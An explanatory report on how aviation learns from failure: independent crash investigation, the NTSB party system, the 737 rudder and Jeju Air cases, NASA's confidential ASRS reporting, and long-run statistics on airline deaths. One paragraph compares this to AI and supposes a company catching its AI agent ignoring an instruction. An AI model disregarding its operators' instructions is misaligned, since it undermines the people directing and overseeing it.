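# Aviation accident investigation and incident reporting as a model for learning from AI failures

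## What is aviation's system for learning from failure, and how safe has flying become?

Commercial aviation is unusually thorough in finding out why flights go wrong. Public investigators reconstruct crashes to establish their causes. Pilots, controllers and mechanics confidentially report their own mistakes and close calls, and regulators don't punish many of those who do. Both the investigations and the reports should lead to changes in aircraft, charts, training or rules, so that crews at other airlines don't run into the same problems. Flying has meanwhile become far safer. A passenger who boarded an airliner around 2020 was about 39 times less likely to die than one who boarded in the early 1970s.

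### Accidents, incidents and near misses

US federal regulations define an aviation accident more narrowly than everyday speech does. Under the eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*, an accident is an event that occurs between the time anyone boards an aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has got off, and in which a person dies or is seriously injured or the aircraft is substantially damaged. A death counts if it comes within 30 days. Serious injuries include most broken bones and any injury that requires more than 48 hours in hospital. Dents in the aircraft's skin and the failure of a single engine do not count as substantial damage.

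An airliner that loses one engine over the Atlantic and lands with everybody unhurt has therefore had an incident, not an accident. The same regulations define an incident as any occurrence other than an accident in the operation of an aircraft that affects or could affect safety.

A near miss is an event that did no harm but could easily have done so. The US definitions have no separate entry for near misses and count them as incidents. Some countries have a separate category for the worst ones. *Definition of aviation accident, serious incident and incident*, from Singapore's Ministry of Transport, uses "serious incident" for an event with a high probability of an accident. Its examples include a take-off from a taxiway and a flight that narrowly avoids hitting the ground. Luck often determines whether such an event becomes an accident. Investigators want to hear about near misses as well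 as accidents because the same errors may lead two aircraft to pass thirty metres apart or to collide.

### Who does what

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency through which 193 member states agree common standards for flying. Annex 13 of these standards covers accident investigation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules, certifies aircraft and operators, and runs air traffic control, as Airways' *How NTSB aviation accident investigations work* explains. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, determines the probable cause and issues safety recommendations, which it cannot impose. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential scheme for reporting mistakes and close calls, and the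 FAA funds it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts Europe's rules, certifies aircraft and parts, and oversees the organisations that build, maintain and fly them, while national safety boards investigate crashes.

### One failure, followed round the loop

Suppose an airliner waiting to land is flying a holding pattern, an oval track that keeps it clear of other traffic. The pilots' chart shows the oval turning right, but the controller's chart shows it turning left. The crew turns right, towards another aircraft. The controller spots the conflict on radar and orders a sharp turn away, and both flights land safely.

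Nobody is hurt and there is no wreckage, so the mismatch stays on the charts unless someone reports it. The first officer files a report with ASRS. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details. If they see a hazard, they remove anything that could identify the reporter and send an alert to whoever has the authority to act, in this case the FAA office responsible for the charts. ASRS cannot correct anything itself, so the FAA office compares the two charts, finds the error and issues a new one. The next crew then turns the way the controller expects.

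A similar case in 2023 involved the holding pattern at the Gipper radio beacon, in airspace that Chicago controllers handle. After an ASRS notice about the pattern, the FAA confirmed that its charts for pilots and controllers showed different directions, and said it should have them corrected by early October.

Now suppose the controller looks up too late and the aircraft collide. This is an accident, so the NTSB takes over. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes a fact-gathering phase in which investigators collect flight logs, maintenance records and interviews, and may travel to the site. The board can also bring in companies and other organisations as parties to the investigation. Perhaps a year or more later, it names the mismatched charts as the probable cause and adds that nobody was responsible for checking one set against the other. It recommends that the FAA create such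 a check. The FAA can decline, but if it agrees, the procedure changes across the country. If the fault had been in the aircraft, such as a cockpit display that drew the oval backwards, the FAA or EASA could have required a fix on every aircraft of that type.

An incident report can lead to the same corrected chart as a crash investigation, without anyone having to die first. Incident reporting also provides far more material. Airlines worldwide had 51 accidents in 2025 on one widely used count, while ASRS, which covers only the United States, received 106,087 reports in 2023, though many of them describe minor slips.

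### Deaths per boarding since 1968

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, produced the best-known long-run measurements of airline safety. Barnett's most recent update, written with Jan Reig Torra, is *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024). The MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the full series of worldwide odds.

| Period | One death per | Deaths per billion boardings (calculated) | Gain on previous period (calculated) |
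|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | 2,860 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 1,330 | 2.1-fold |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 770 | 1.7-fold |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 370 | 2.1-fold |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 127 | 2.9-fold |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 73 | 1.7-fold |

Dividing 13.7 million by 350,000 gives 39.1, the 39-fold fall. The midpoints of the first and last periods are 47.5 years apart, and the 47.5th root of 39.1 is about 1.080. Dividing the risk by 1.080 each year is a yearly fall of 7.4 per cent, which halves the risk roughly every nine years. Barnett and Reig Torra give about 7 per cent a year, and Euronews' *Flying on a plane is safer now than ever before, study finds* (2024) gives 7.5. The rounding matters because, over 47.5 years, an exact 7 per cent would compound to only a 31-fold fall.

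Other analysts prefer deaths per passenger mile or fatal accidents per flight hour. Barnett chose deaths per boarding because passengers want to know how likely they are to die on a given journey. In *World Airline Safety*, Barnett (2019) acknowledges a flaw in this measure, which is that it depends on how full the aircraft was. If a Boeing 737 flies into a mountain and everyone on board dies, the crash adds 150 deaths to the count if the cabin was full but about 50 if it was one-third full, even though the lesson about safety is the same. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the trade body of more than 370 airlines, avoids this problem with its "fatality risk", which weights each crash by the share of people on board who died, whatever the size of the aircraft.

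The last period in Barnett's series covers five years, while the others cover ten. Its 1.7-fold safety gain is smaller than the 2.9-fold gain before it, but the midpoints of those two periods are only seven and a half years apart. The annual gain is 7.1 per cent, close to the long-run pace. One disaster can also distort the figures more easily over a shorter period. The study sorts countries into three groups. In the two safer ones, 153 passengers died in those five years, 123 of them in a China Eastern crash in 2022.

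The odds of death continued to fall during the Covid-19 pandemic, from 1 in 11.1 million between January 2018 and February 2020 to 1 in 17 million from then to the end of 2022, according to *Steady Improvement* (2024), an article by Linda Werfelman of the Flight Safety Foundation that the insurance broker Gallagher republished. Barnett and Reig Torra also estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that Covid-19 infections caught on board led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide. They excluded these deaths from the series, which counts only accidents and deliberate attacks. The exclusion keeps the periods comparable, but they estimated that in the two safer groups of countries, infections on board caused far more deaths than crashes and attacks did.

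Risk also varies widely around the world average. In the two safer groups of countries, which include the United States, the European Union, China, Brazil and India, the risk of dying on a flight in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would go about 220,000 years, on average, before a fatal one. In the remaining countries, the risk was 36.5 times that of the safest group, or roughly 1 in 2.2 million, which is close to the world average around the turn of the century. Risk in these countries has also roughly halved, but they are not catching up with the safer groups.

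The airlines' safety record does not extend to all flying. Of the 116 people who died in EU air accidents in 2025, four were in commercial air transport and 109 in private flying, training and other non-commercial operations, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *EU aviation deaths soar to 116 in 2025, mostly private flights* (2026). Barnett measures the fall in airline deaths without claiming to explain it, but he suggests that technology, training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and NTSB all contributed.

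### The latest figures, and why one year proves little

IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died. IATA puts more weight on five-year averages, which fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, or by about 5 per cent a year. That is slower than Barnett's 7.4 per cent, but the two figures measure different things, because IATA counts a crash that kills one person the same as a crash that kills two hundred.

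One or two crashes can account for most of a year's deaths in flying. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists 72 deaths on board from one fatal accident in 2023, 244 from seven in 2024 and 394 from eight in 2025, a more than fivefold rise in two years. Two crashes account for 77 per cent of the 2025 total: Air India flight 171 at Ahmedabad, where 241 people on board died, and PSA Airlines flight 5342, which collided with a helicopter in Washington, where 64 did. Without the Air India crash, the 2025 toll would have been 153, well below that of 2024.

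Yearly deaths varied even more in earlier years. According to *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*, from MIT News, 12 people died in air travel in 2017 and 473 in 2018. That 39-fold rise is as large as the entire fall since the 1970s, yet nobody thinks flying returned to the standards of 1972. Disasters are now so rare that yearly totals are mostly noise. Barnett makes this point in *Aviation Safety: A Whole New World?* (2020) and works in decades for that reason.

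ICAO and IATA disagree about whether fatal accidents rose or fell in 2025. ICAO's latest global figures, published in July 2026, show 85 accidents in 2025, four of them fatal, down from ten fatal accidents in 2024. IATA's figures show fatal accidents rising from seven to eight. ICAO covers only scheduled flights, while IATA includes charters. IATA also excludes events that cause serious injuries but no deaths or major aircraft damage, which probably explains much of its lower accident total. Both organisations agree that deaths rose. ICAO's figure went from 72 in 2023 to 296 in 2024, according to ICAO (2025), and then to 387 in 2025. The Air India crash caused 260 of those 387 deaths, 19 of them on the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Mixed Results* (2026).

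ICAO's total for 2025 equals 78 deaths per billion passengers, or about 1 in 12.8 million. That is close to Barnett and Reig Torra's figure for 2018–2022, although ICAO's includes crew and people on the ground. Without the Air India crash, the 2025 rate would have been about 25 per billion.

IATA's five-year average fatality risk fell from 0.21 per million flights in the period ending in 2016 to 0.12 in the period ending in 2019, but it was 0.12 again in the period ending in 2025. This may be the start of a plateau, or it may be bad luck. At that rate, five years of world flying contain the equivalent of only about twenty crashes with no survivors, so three more or fewer would change the average by 15 per cent.

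People who worry about AI cite aviation for its half-century safety trend. Many of them doubt that companies and governments will learn from AI failures before a very large one, and some think institutions are not capable of it. Airlines look like a counterexample. They compete with one another and answer to different governments, yet their staff report details of their own mistakes, and the risk to each passenger kept halving while traffic grew. A company that catches its AI agent ignoring an instruction is also in a similar position to the first officer with the wrong chart. It knows something that everyone running a similar system would want to know, and it has reasons to keep quiet.

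## How does a crash investigation work, and why is it kept apart from regulators and courts?

After a crash, police, insurers, the airline, the manufacturer and the victims' families all want to know what happened, and several of them want to know whom to charge or sue. International treaty rules give control of the wreckage to an investigator who does neither. The latest edition of these rules, which date from 1951, is ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024). It gives investigations one objective, the prevention of accidents and incidents, and adds: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Countries must keep an investigation separate from any court case or disciplinary process, and the investigating body must be independent of the aviation authorities. ICAO added the rule on separation in 1994 and the standard on an independent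 authority only in 2016.

### From the crash site to the final report

The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. If the crash is in international waters, the country of registration leads. The lead country can delegate all or part of the work to another country by agreement. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. If a Brazilian airline's Boeing crashed in Portugal, Portugal would lead, and Brazil and the United States could send representatives with advisers from the airline and from Boeing. The representatives and their advisers may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussions about causes. In return, they must share any relevant information they have, and may not disclose the investigation's progress without Portugal's consent. A country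 whose citizens died may also send an expert, with narrower rights.

Portugal would have to guard the site and photograph any evidence that might disappear. Its investigator-in-charge would control the wreckage and the flight recorders, and would have to get the recorders read promptly, in another country's laboratory if Portugal lacked a suitable one. Prosecutors may want the same evidence, so ICAO suggests that a court official carry the recordings to the laboratory. This keeps them in the court's custody while the engineers get their data. If investigators suspect sabotage or a hijacking, they must alert the security authorities. In the United States the FBI then takes over, as it did after the explosion of TWA flight 800 in 1996, according to Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*.

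The lead country sends the other countries a preliminary report of early facts within thirty days, and ICAO recommends publishing a version if the crash has drawn wide attention. It later sends them a draft of the final report and allows thirty days for comments, or sixty if another country asks for more time. It must either revise the text to reflect the comments or, if the country that made them wishes, attach them to the report, so readers can see where governments disagreed. The final report should be public within twelve months if possible. If it isn't, the lead country must publish a progress statement on every anniversary of the crash.

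In the report, investigators identify causes, which are the actions, omissions or conditions that led to the accident. They may also identify contributing factors, whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Neither term implies fault, and nor does the NTSB's term "probable cause". Investigators can name a captain's late decision as a cause without implying that the captain deserves punishment. They can issue safety recommendations at any stage of the investigation. A country that receives one must reply within ninety days, but it may decline to act if it gives reasons.

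Investigators may not release witness statements, cockpit voice recordings, medical details or their own working opinions for purposes other than the accident investigation, unless a designated authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm to this and future investigations. Under ICAO's rules, the public never hears the cockpit audio, and investigators do not publish the names of those involved. Evidence is kept confidential because people might stop talking to investigators if their statements could be used in a trial. But the authority can sometimes decide in a prosecutor's favor.

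### How the United States separated its investigators

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the US Department of Commerce, which also had the job of promoting aviation, responsible for investigating crashes. The department published a few full reports that named the airline and the probable cause, but stopped after the industry objected (Rosa, 2018, *Federal Accident Investigations*). For some years it released only tables of statistics and refused to show its reports even to members of Congress. Officials had no power to compel testimony, and they defended the secrecy by arguing that pilots who feared for their jobs would not talk if their words became public. They also thought that lawyers would use the reports to win damages large enough to put airlines out of business.

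The policy broke down after a 1931 crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne. Investigators issued conflicting explanations, then retracted them when they found a mechanical defect present in every Fokker F-10A. The government took the aircraft out of passenger service without telling the public why. In 1934 Congress imposed a compromise. The department had to publish the probable cause of every fatal accident and could now summon witnesses and evidence, but nobody could use its reports in court. This rule was intended from the start partly to protect companies from lawsuits, though people now usually defend it as a way to get witnesses to speak freely.

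Crash investigators did not become independent of the regulator for another forty years. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, and separated it completely in 1974. The board now reports to Congress. *How Safe Is Our Health Care System?*, published by the US government's health research agency, AHRQ, summarises a talk in which the NTSB's Benjamin Berman explained that the board was separated so that it could investigate vigorously in industries that other agencies regulate. The board may need to examine the FAA's own role in a crash, since the FAA's certification decisions or air traffic control may have contributed to it.

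The ban on using reports in court is still law, although judges have narrowed it. As written, it keeps every part of an NTSB report out of civil suits for damages. In two 1960s cases, appeal courts ruled that lawyers could use the board's factual findings but not its opinion on the cause. That distinction was easy to apply while the NTSB published the facts and the cause in separate documents. By 2018 it had begun to combine them, and a federal court in Louisiana struck a whole combined report from the record. Rosa also describes a suit over six fishermen who died in a sinking, in which the judge forbade the families' expert to mention anything based on the NTSB's report.

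People can still sue, but their lawyers have to prove the cause again with their own experts, often after a long wait for the NTSB to release the wreckage and data. The ban, as worded, does not cover criminal trials.

### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees, far too few to include an expert on every aircraft component, so it invites outside organisations to join investigations as "parties" and provide specialists. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the FAA is a party by law and that the board picks the others for their technical knowledge. They typically include the airline, the manufacturer and the unions. Lawyers may not take part. Slides from the National Academies list plaintiffs and insurers as excluded too, so bereaved families cannot take part even though the manufacturer can.

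A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, but their employer may lose a lot of money if they find a fault in it. In the TWA 800 investigation, for example, Boeing told investigators it had no studies that could prove or disprove their theory that fuel vapour had exploded in the 747's centre tank. It later turned out to have one on fuel vapour in the military version of the aircraft.

*Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), an outside review that NTSB chairman Jim Hall commissioned from RAND, concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances but has built-in conflicts of interest that could compromise an investigation, or appear to. It also raised concerns that NTSB staff lacked training, equipment and laboratories. The two problems make each other worse, since investigators who know less than the manufacturer may not realise what to ask for.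 RAND wanted to strengthen the party system rather than abolish it.

Norman Mineta, a former congressman who had chaired the subcommittee that oversaw the NTSB, defended the system in Salon (1999). He couldn't recall a party withholding information, and thought the conflicts of interest kept everyone honest. Every party wants to avoid blame, so each has a motive to expose the others' weak arguments. This is a good reason to include several parties with opposed interests, but they are less able to check each other when only one of them knows that a document exists, as with Boeing's study of the fuel tank.

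After RAND's review, the Congressional Research Service (2006) reported continuing concern about the NTSB's dependence on experts with a stake in its findings, and about companies that lobbied its officials over the wording of those findings. Some critics wanted the board to use experts from government laboratories and universities instead. That would remove the conflict of interest, but a university engineer is unlikely to know a particular Boeing valve as well as the people who designed it.

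### The Boeing 737 rudder

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, was approaching Colorado Springs when it rolled over and dived into the ground, killing all 25 people on board. After 21 months, the NTSB had not found the cause. It thought a fault in the controls or violent air off the mountains could explain the crash, but it had no conclusive evidence for either.

On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427, another 737, was approaching Pittsburgh at 190 knots when it met the turbulent wake of an airliner about four miles ahead. The wake rolled it to the left. The roll should have been easy to correct, but the aircraft kept rolling, stalled and hit the ground 28 seconds later. All 132 people on board died.

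Investigators calculated from the flight path that the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right, had moved as far left as it could. Boeing, the FAA and the other parties accepted this, according to the FAA's *Boeing Model 737-3B7*, but they disagreed about why it had moved. A pilot might have pressed the wrong pedal, or the rudder might have moved by itself or in the opposite direction to the pilot's command. Investigators could not tell which from the flight recorder because it had not recorded the positions of the pedals or the rudder.

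Investigators suspected a valve in the hydraulic unit that moves the rudder. The valve contains two sliding cylinders, or slides, one inside the other. Only the inner slide moves for slow rudder movements, while for fast ones the outer slide moves too and lets more fluid through. If the outer slide jams against its housing, the inner one can travel too far. The openings then no longer line up and fluid flows the wrong way, so the rudder goes left when the pilot presses the right pedal. The pilot's natural reaction is to press harder, which keeps the rudder where it is. In laboratory tests, the pedal being pressed pushed back as though someone were pressing the other one.

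Whether the crew could recover depended on their speed. Pilots can counter a rudder with the ailerons, the wing panels that roll the aircraft. But below what engineers came to call the crossover speed, the ailerons are too weak to overcome a fully deflected rudder. USAir 427 was almost exactly at that speed. The FAA account suggests that a few more knots would have let the crew stop the roll. They also pulled back on the controls, which stalled the aircraft and made recovery harder.

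The valve, however, showed no sign of having jammed. A metal chip in the hydraulic fluid could have jammed it, but Boeing's tests showed that the valve would cut through any chip small enough to pass the filters, and that the cut would leave a mark. Under the microscope, the outer slide from the crashed aircraft had no such marks. Engineers also tested whether heat could have jammed the valve, by chilling a rudder unit in the laboratory and then pumping in hot fluid. In one case the outer slide expanded and jammed, and the rudder reversed. But a limited series of test flights never produced temperatures as extreme as those in the laboratory, and Boeing concluded that heat could not have caused such a jam on USAir 427.

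On 9 June 1996, the rudder of a third 737, Eastwind Airlines flight 517, swung hard to the right near Richmond, Virginia. The aircraft was flying faster than USAir 427 had been, so the ailerons could counteract the rudder and the crew landed safely. Investigators could now interview a pilot who had felt the pedals and test an intact aircraft. The NTSB found that the rudder went right when the captain commanded left, consistent with a jam of the outer slide (FAA, 2022).

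In March 1999, after the longest aviation investigation in its history, the NTSB announced that a jammed valve had most likely reversed the rudder of USAir 427. It applied the same explanation to Eastwind 517 and to United 585, which had crashed eight years earlier.

Boeing and the FAA did not accept that the evidence established the cause, according to AVweb's *USAir 427*. Boeing argued that the NTSB should name a probable cause only on conclusive evidence. The pilots' union replied that some jams leave no marks. The FAA could not rule out a jammed valve but saw no conclusive proof of one. Boeing's and the FAA's doubts were reasonable, since the NTSB relied on calculations, a laboratory demonstration and one surviving crew, and never found physical traces of a jam. A prosecutor could hardly have convicted anyone on such evidence, but a safety board has an easier task because it only needs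 to work out which explanation fits best and how to prevent a repetition. The FAA ordered some new rudder parts in 1997, before the NTSB had reached its conclusion, and in 2002 it required a complete redesign that protected passengers whether or not the NTSB was right.

The case is also a good argument for separating investigators from regulators. The FAA had certified the 737's rudder in 1967, assuming that a reversal was impossible and that the ailerons could counteract any jam. If the FAA had also run the investigation, it would have been judging its own decision, and it might well have stopped without finding a cause.

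The evidence on the party system is mixed but mostly favourable. Boeing provided the simulator for the early studies of the wake, helped develop the computer model of it, and knew more about the valve than anyone else. The pilots' union argued against Boeing's position, and the NTSB ruled against Boeing. But the investigators also needed luck. If the Eastwind flight had been slower when its rudder moved, it might have crashed like the other two, leaving no pilot to interview.

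### Missing reports

Most investigations get far less time and money than the one into USAir 427, and many never produce a proper report. IATA found that countries had completed only 63 per cent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations. Investigations routinely take more than a year, so IATA left out accidents after 2023, and the missing reports are therefore not just recent ones. Some countries finish reports but do not publish them, and others publish reports without clear recommendations.

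| Region | Reports completed as required |
|---|---|
| Africa | 19% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 60% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% |
| North Asia | 67% |
| Asia-Pacific | 68% |
| Europe | 75% |
| North America | 78% |
| Commonwealth of Independent States (most of the former Soviet Union) | 81% |

African airlines had about seven times the world's average accident rate in 2021–2025, so Africa has the most to learn from its accidents. The airlines had roughly eight accidents a year, and a completion rate of 19 per cent would produce only one or two proper reports a year. IATA often cannot classify African accidents, partly because it lacks information. It attributes some of the gap to a shortage of trained investigators and wants other countries to help.

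A high completion rate does not guarantee good investigations. The former Soviet states have the highest rate in the table, but the figures do not measure whether investigators were free to blame a ministry or a state airline. ICAO also has little power over a country that will not publish its report. Other countries that took part in the investigation may ask the lead country to let them release their own statement about the safety problems, and ICAO treats thirty days of silence as permission. If the lead country refuses, the rules provide no further step.

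### The Jeju Air crash

South Korea has plenty of trained investigators, but many people doubted that they were independent. On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed at Muan airport with its wheels up, slid off the runway and hit a concrete structure that held the antennas of a localizer, a radio system that guides landing aircraft. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. Authorities found traces of bird strikes in the engines, but both flight recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash. Many experts also blame the concrete, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026), an Associated Press story. Structures that close to a runway are supposed to break when an aircraft hits them.

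The country's Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board was then part of the transport ministry, which also regulated airports. In July 2025 the board planned to announce that birds had hit both engines and that the pilots had shut down the less damaged one. Bereaved families objected that this put the blame on the dead pilots before the board had dealt with the concrete, and the board called off the announcement.

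In August 2026, police asked prosecutors to indict seven ministry officials over press statements, issued within two days of the crash, that the localizer installation complied with the rules. According to *불리한 규정 빼고 "규정 맞다"…무안공항 참사 국토부 7명 송치* (임, 2026), police allege that the officials knew this was untrue and quoted only the rules that suited them. Police found no message ordering the omission and no evidence that the minister was involved. The ministry declined to comment.

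*항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수* (정, 2026) reports that by July 2026 South Korea had moved the board out of the transport ministry and placed it under the Prime Minister. Its new chair, the aerospace engineer Choi Ki-young, promised to speed up the Jeju Air investigation and strengthen the board's independence. The change resembles the one the United States made in 1974 but does not go as far. The Prime Minister also leads the government that includes the transport ministry, whereas the NTSB reports to Congress. The Korean board can have up to eleven members, but only two are full-time.

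The new arrangement does little to separate the investigation from the criminal case. Police are investigating 74 people and are waiting for the board's findings to help determine who was responsible for the deaths. Anyone the board interviews therefore has reason to be careful about what they say. By late August 2026, twenty months after the crash, the board had not announced a cause.

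## How does confidential reporting of mistakes and near misses work?

When a flight lands safely after a mistake, often only the crew knows about it. After a 1974 crash that another airline's pilots could have warned about, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to collect reports of such mistakes.

### The crash of TWA 514

On 1 December 1974, high crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and TWA flight 514, a Boeing 727, diverted to Dulles. When it was 44 miles out, a controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the crew believed that a controller would clear them for the approach only when no high ground lay in their way, but the controller expected them to follow the altitudes on their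 chart.

The chart showed the approach from above and from the side. The view from above gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for a nearby stretch of the route. The side view covered only the last six miles and showed 1,800 feet. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* recounts that the captain called this "the bottom". On the way down he noticed the higher figure, but decided it did not apply because the aircraft was not on that stretch. The first officer aimed for 1,800 feet, but the aircraft sank slightly below that in turbulence and hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet. All 92 people on board died.

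The NTSB found that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. The NTSB did not name the airline, but *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), an article in the ASRS newsletter CALLBACK, identifies it as United. The United crew had also descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out. They landed normally and realised the mistake only when they looked at the chart again on the ground. United had started an anonymous reporting programme that January and promised not to punish anyone for what they reported, so the crew told the company.

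A United representative followed up on the report by contacting the Dulles tower, and understood that controllers would in future issue this clearance about 30 miles out and watch the aircraft on radar when they had time. The airline also went through the chart with several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. It concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA, but sent its own crews a notice warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally left pilots on their own. TWA's pilots never received the notice, because airlines had no established way to share such warnings.

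A national reporting scheme might have got United's warning to TWA in time, but the FAA already knew about the problem. The US Air Force and TWA itself had told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the phrase. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act, despite having known for several years, as a contributing factor in the crash.

### Why the FAA handed the scheme to NASA

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. They asked the FAA for a reporting scheme with immunity, and the FAA introduced one within five months. Under the terms in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days. The waiver did not apply to accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

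The reports went to the FAA, which could suspend a pilot's licence. Reporters could tick a box to ask for anonymity, but the FAA promised it only as far as the law permitted. Pilots therefore had to admit mistakes in signed reports and trust the agency not to suspend their licences. William Reynard, a lawyer and pilot who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the industry's misgivings about this soon became obvious.

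The FAA then asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA could use them in its aviation research and had no power to punish anyone. It began taking reports on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 in the first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. To keep the scheme independent, NASA does not let its analysts hold jobs with the FAA or an airline while they do this work. Most of the analysts are retired controllers and mechanics, or active and retired pilots.

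### One report's path through ASRS

Suppose a captain mishears an instruction and descends to 9,000 feet instead of 10,000, passing uncomfortably close to another aircraft. That evening the captain fills in a form on the ASRS website. The captain enters a name and contact details in the identification strip at the top, then describes what happened and why in the rest of the form.

Analysts first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident, because ASRS cannot keep either confidential. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. The captain's report describes neither, so it stays with ASRS. The analysts look for other reports of the same event, perhaps from the first officer or the controller, and combine them into one record.

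ASRS keeps basic details of every report, such as the place, the type of aircraft and the kind of event, but doesn't study them all in the same depth. Connell (2017), the scheme's director at the time, said in the presentation *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* that a few kinds of event always get a full analysis. These include near mid-air collisions, flight towards high ground and loss of control, so the captain's near miss would get a full analysis.

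An analyst might now call the captain to ask whether the crew read the altitude back and whether the controller noticed anything wrong. The analyst cannot call the controller to check the captain's story, because ASRS rules forbid analysts from contacting other people to verify or refute a report. Analysts record what may have contributed to the event and what stopped it from becoming an accident. In this case, the other crew may have seen the captain's aircraft and turned away.

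Once the analyst has no more questions, ASRS stamps the identification strip with the date and returns it to the captain as a receipt, keeping no copy. After the analyst removes the identifying details, ASRS destroys the original report. The edited account can then lead to an alert, or appear in a public database or the newsletter. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached the scheme's confidentiality since NASA took over.

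### What the limited immunity covers

Reporters get two kinds of protection, which Reynard calls use immunity and transactional immunity. Under use immunity, the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. Federal regulations have included this rule since 1979, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

The FAA might still find out about the captain's descent from radar records or from the other crew. It can then open a case and rule that the captain broke the regulations. This is where transactional immunity, or the waiver of the penalty, comes in. The captain produces the stamped strip, and the FAA will impose neither a fine nor a licence suspension if all of these conditions hold:

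- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the qualifications or competence for the job.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed a violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

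The finding of a violation still stands and would apparently count when the FAA applies the five-year condition, so although pilots can report any number of mistakes, they can't keep escaping penalties for them. Most air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

The FAA narrowed the waiver in July 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters should have it at all. Reynard thinks the original version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the scheme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He considers use immunity essential, but thinks a reporting scheme could conceivably succeed without the waiver.

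Because accidents are excluded, the protection depends partly on luck. When the captain descends to the wrong altitude, the waiver applies if the plane misses the other aircraft but not if the two collide, although the mistake is the same. Whether the law should treat these cases differently is part of a wider argument about fair punishment.

### What the numbers can and cannot show

ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and now generally gets more than 10,000 a month, according to CALLBACK (2026). NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* puts the upper range at about 126,000 a year. Of these, 107,100 (85 per cent) come from airlines forwarding reports their staff have already made internally, and about 240 arrive on paper. Processing costs roughly $3 million a year, or about $24 a report.

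In the mid-1990s, when the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had about 297,000 reports, Reynard wrote that more than 70 per cent of them described human errors, and that most people were frank about their own. Crash investigators rarely get such frank accounts, because the pilots have often died or fear a lawsuit.

Confidential reports contain only what people remember or believe. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. It also warns that nobody knows how many similar events go unreported, and advises against using the reports to measure trends.

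If pilots report 100 altitude mistakes one year and 200 the next, they may have made more mistakes, reported a larger share of them, or both. ASRS staff can't tell which, because they don't know how many mistakes pilots made or what share they reported.

| | Mistakes | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if mistakes doubled | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
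| Second year, if reporting doubled | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, if mistakes halved and reporting quadrupled | 500 | 40% | 200 |

Flying became twice as dangerous in the second row and twice as safe in the last, yet the number of reports is the same in both. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to count the mistakes another way, such as from radar records.

Annual ASRS reports more than doubled, from 45,603 in 2007 to 92,228 in 2015. This was probably because more people reported, or more airlines forwarded their reports, rather than because flying became more dangerous, since passengers' risk of death was falling worldwide at the time. Reports then fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

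The number of reports can change because safety has changed or because people have become more or less willing to report. FOCA, the Swiss civil aviation office, handled 14,972 incident reports in 2025 and attributes the rise since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. In the United States, monthly reports from members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that the season, better safety or less willingness to report could each explain the fall.

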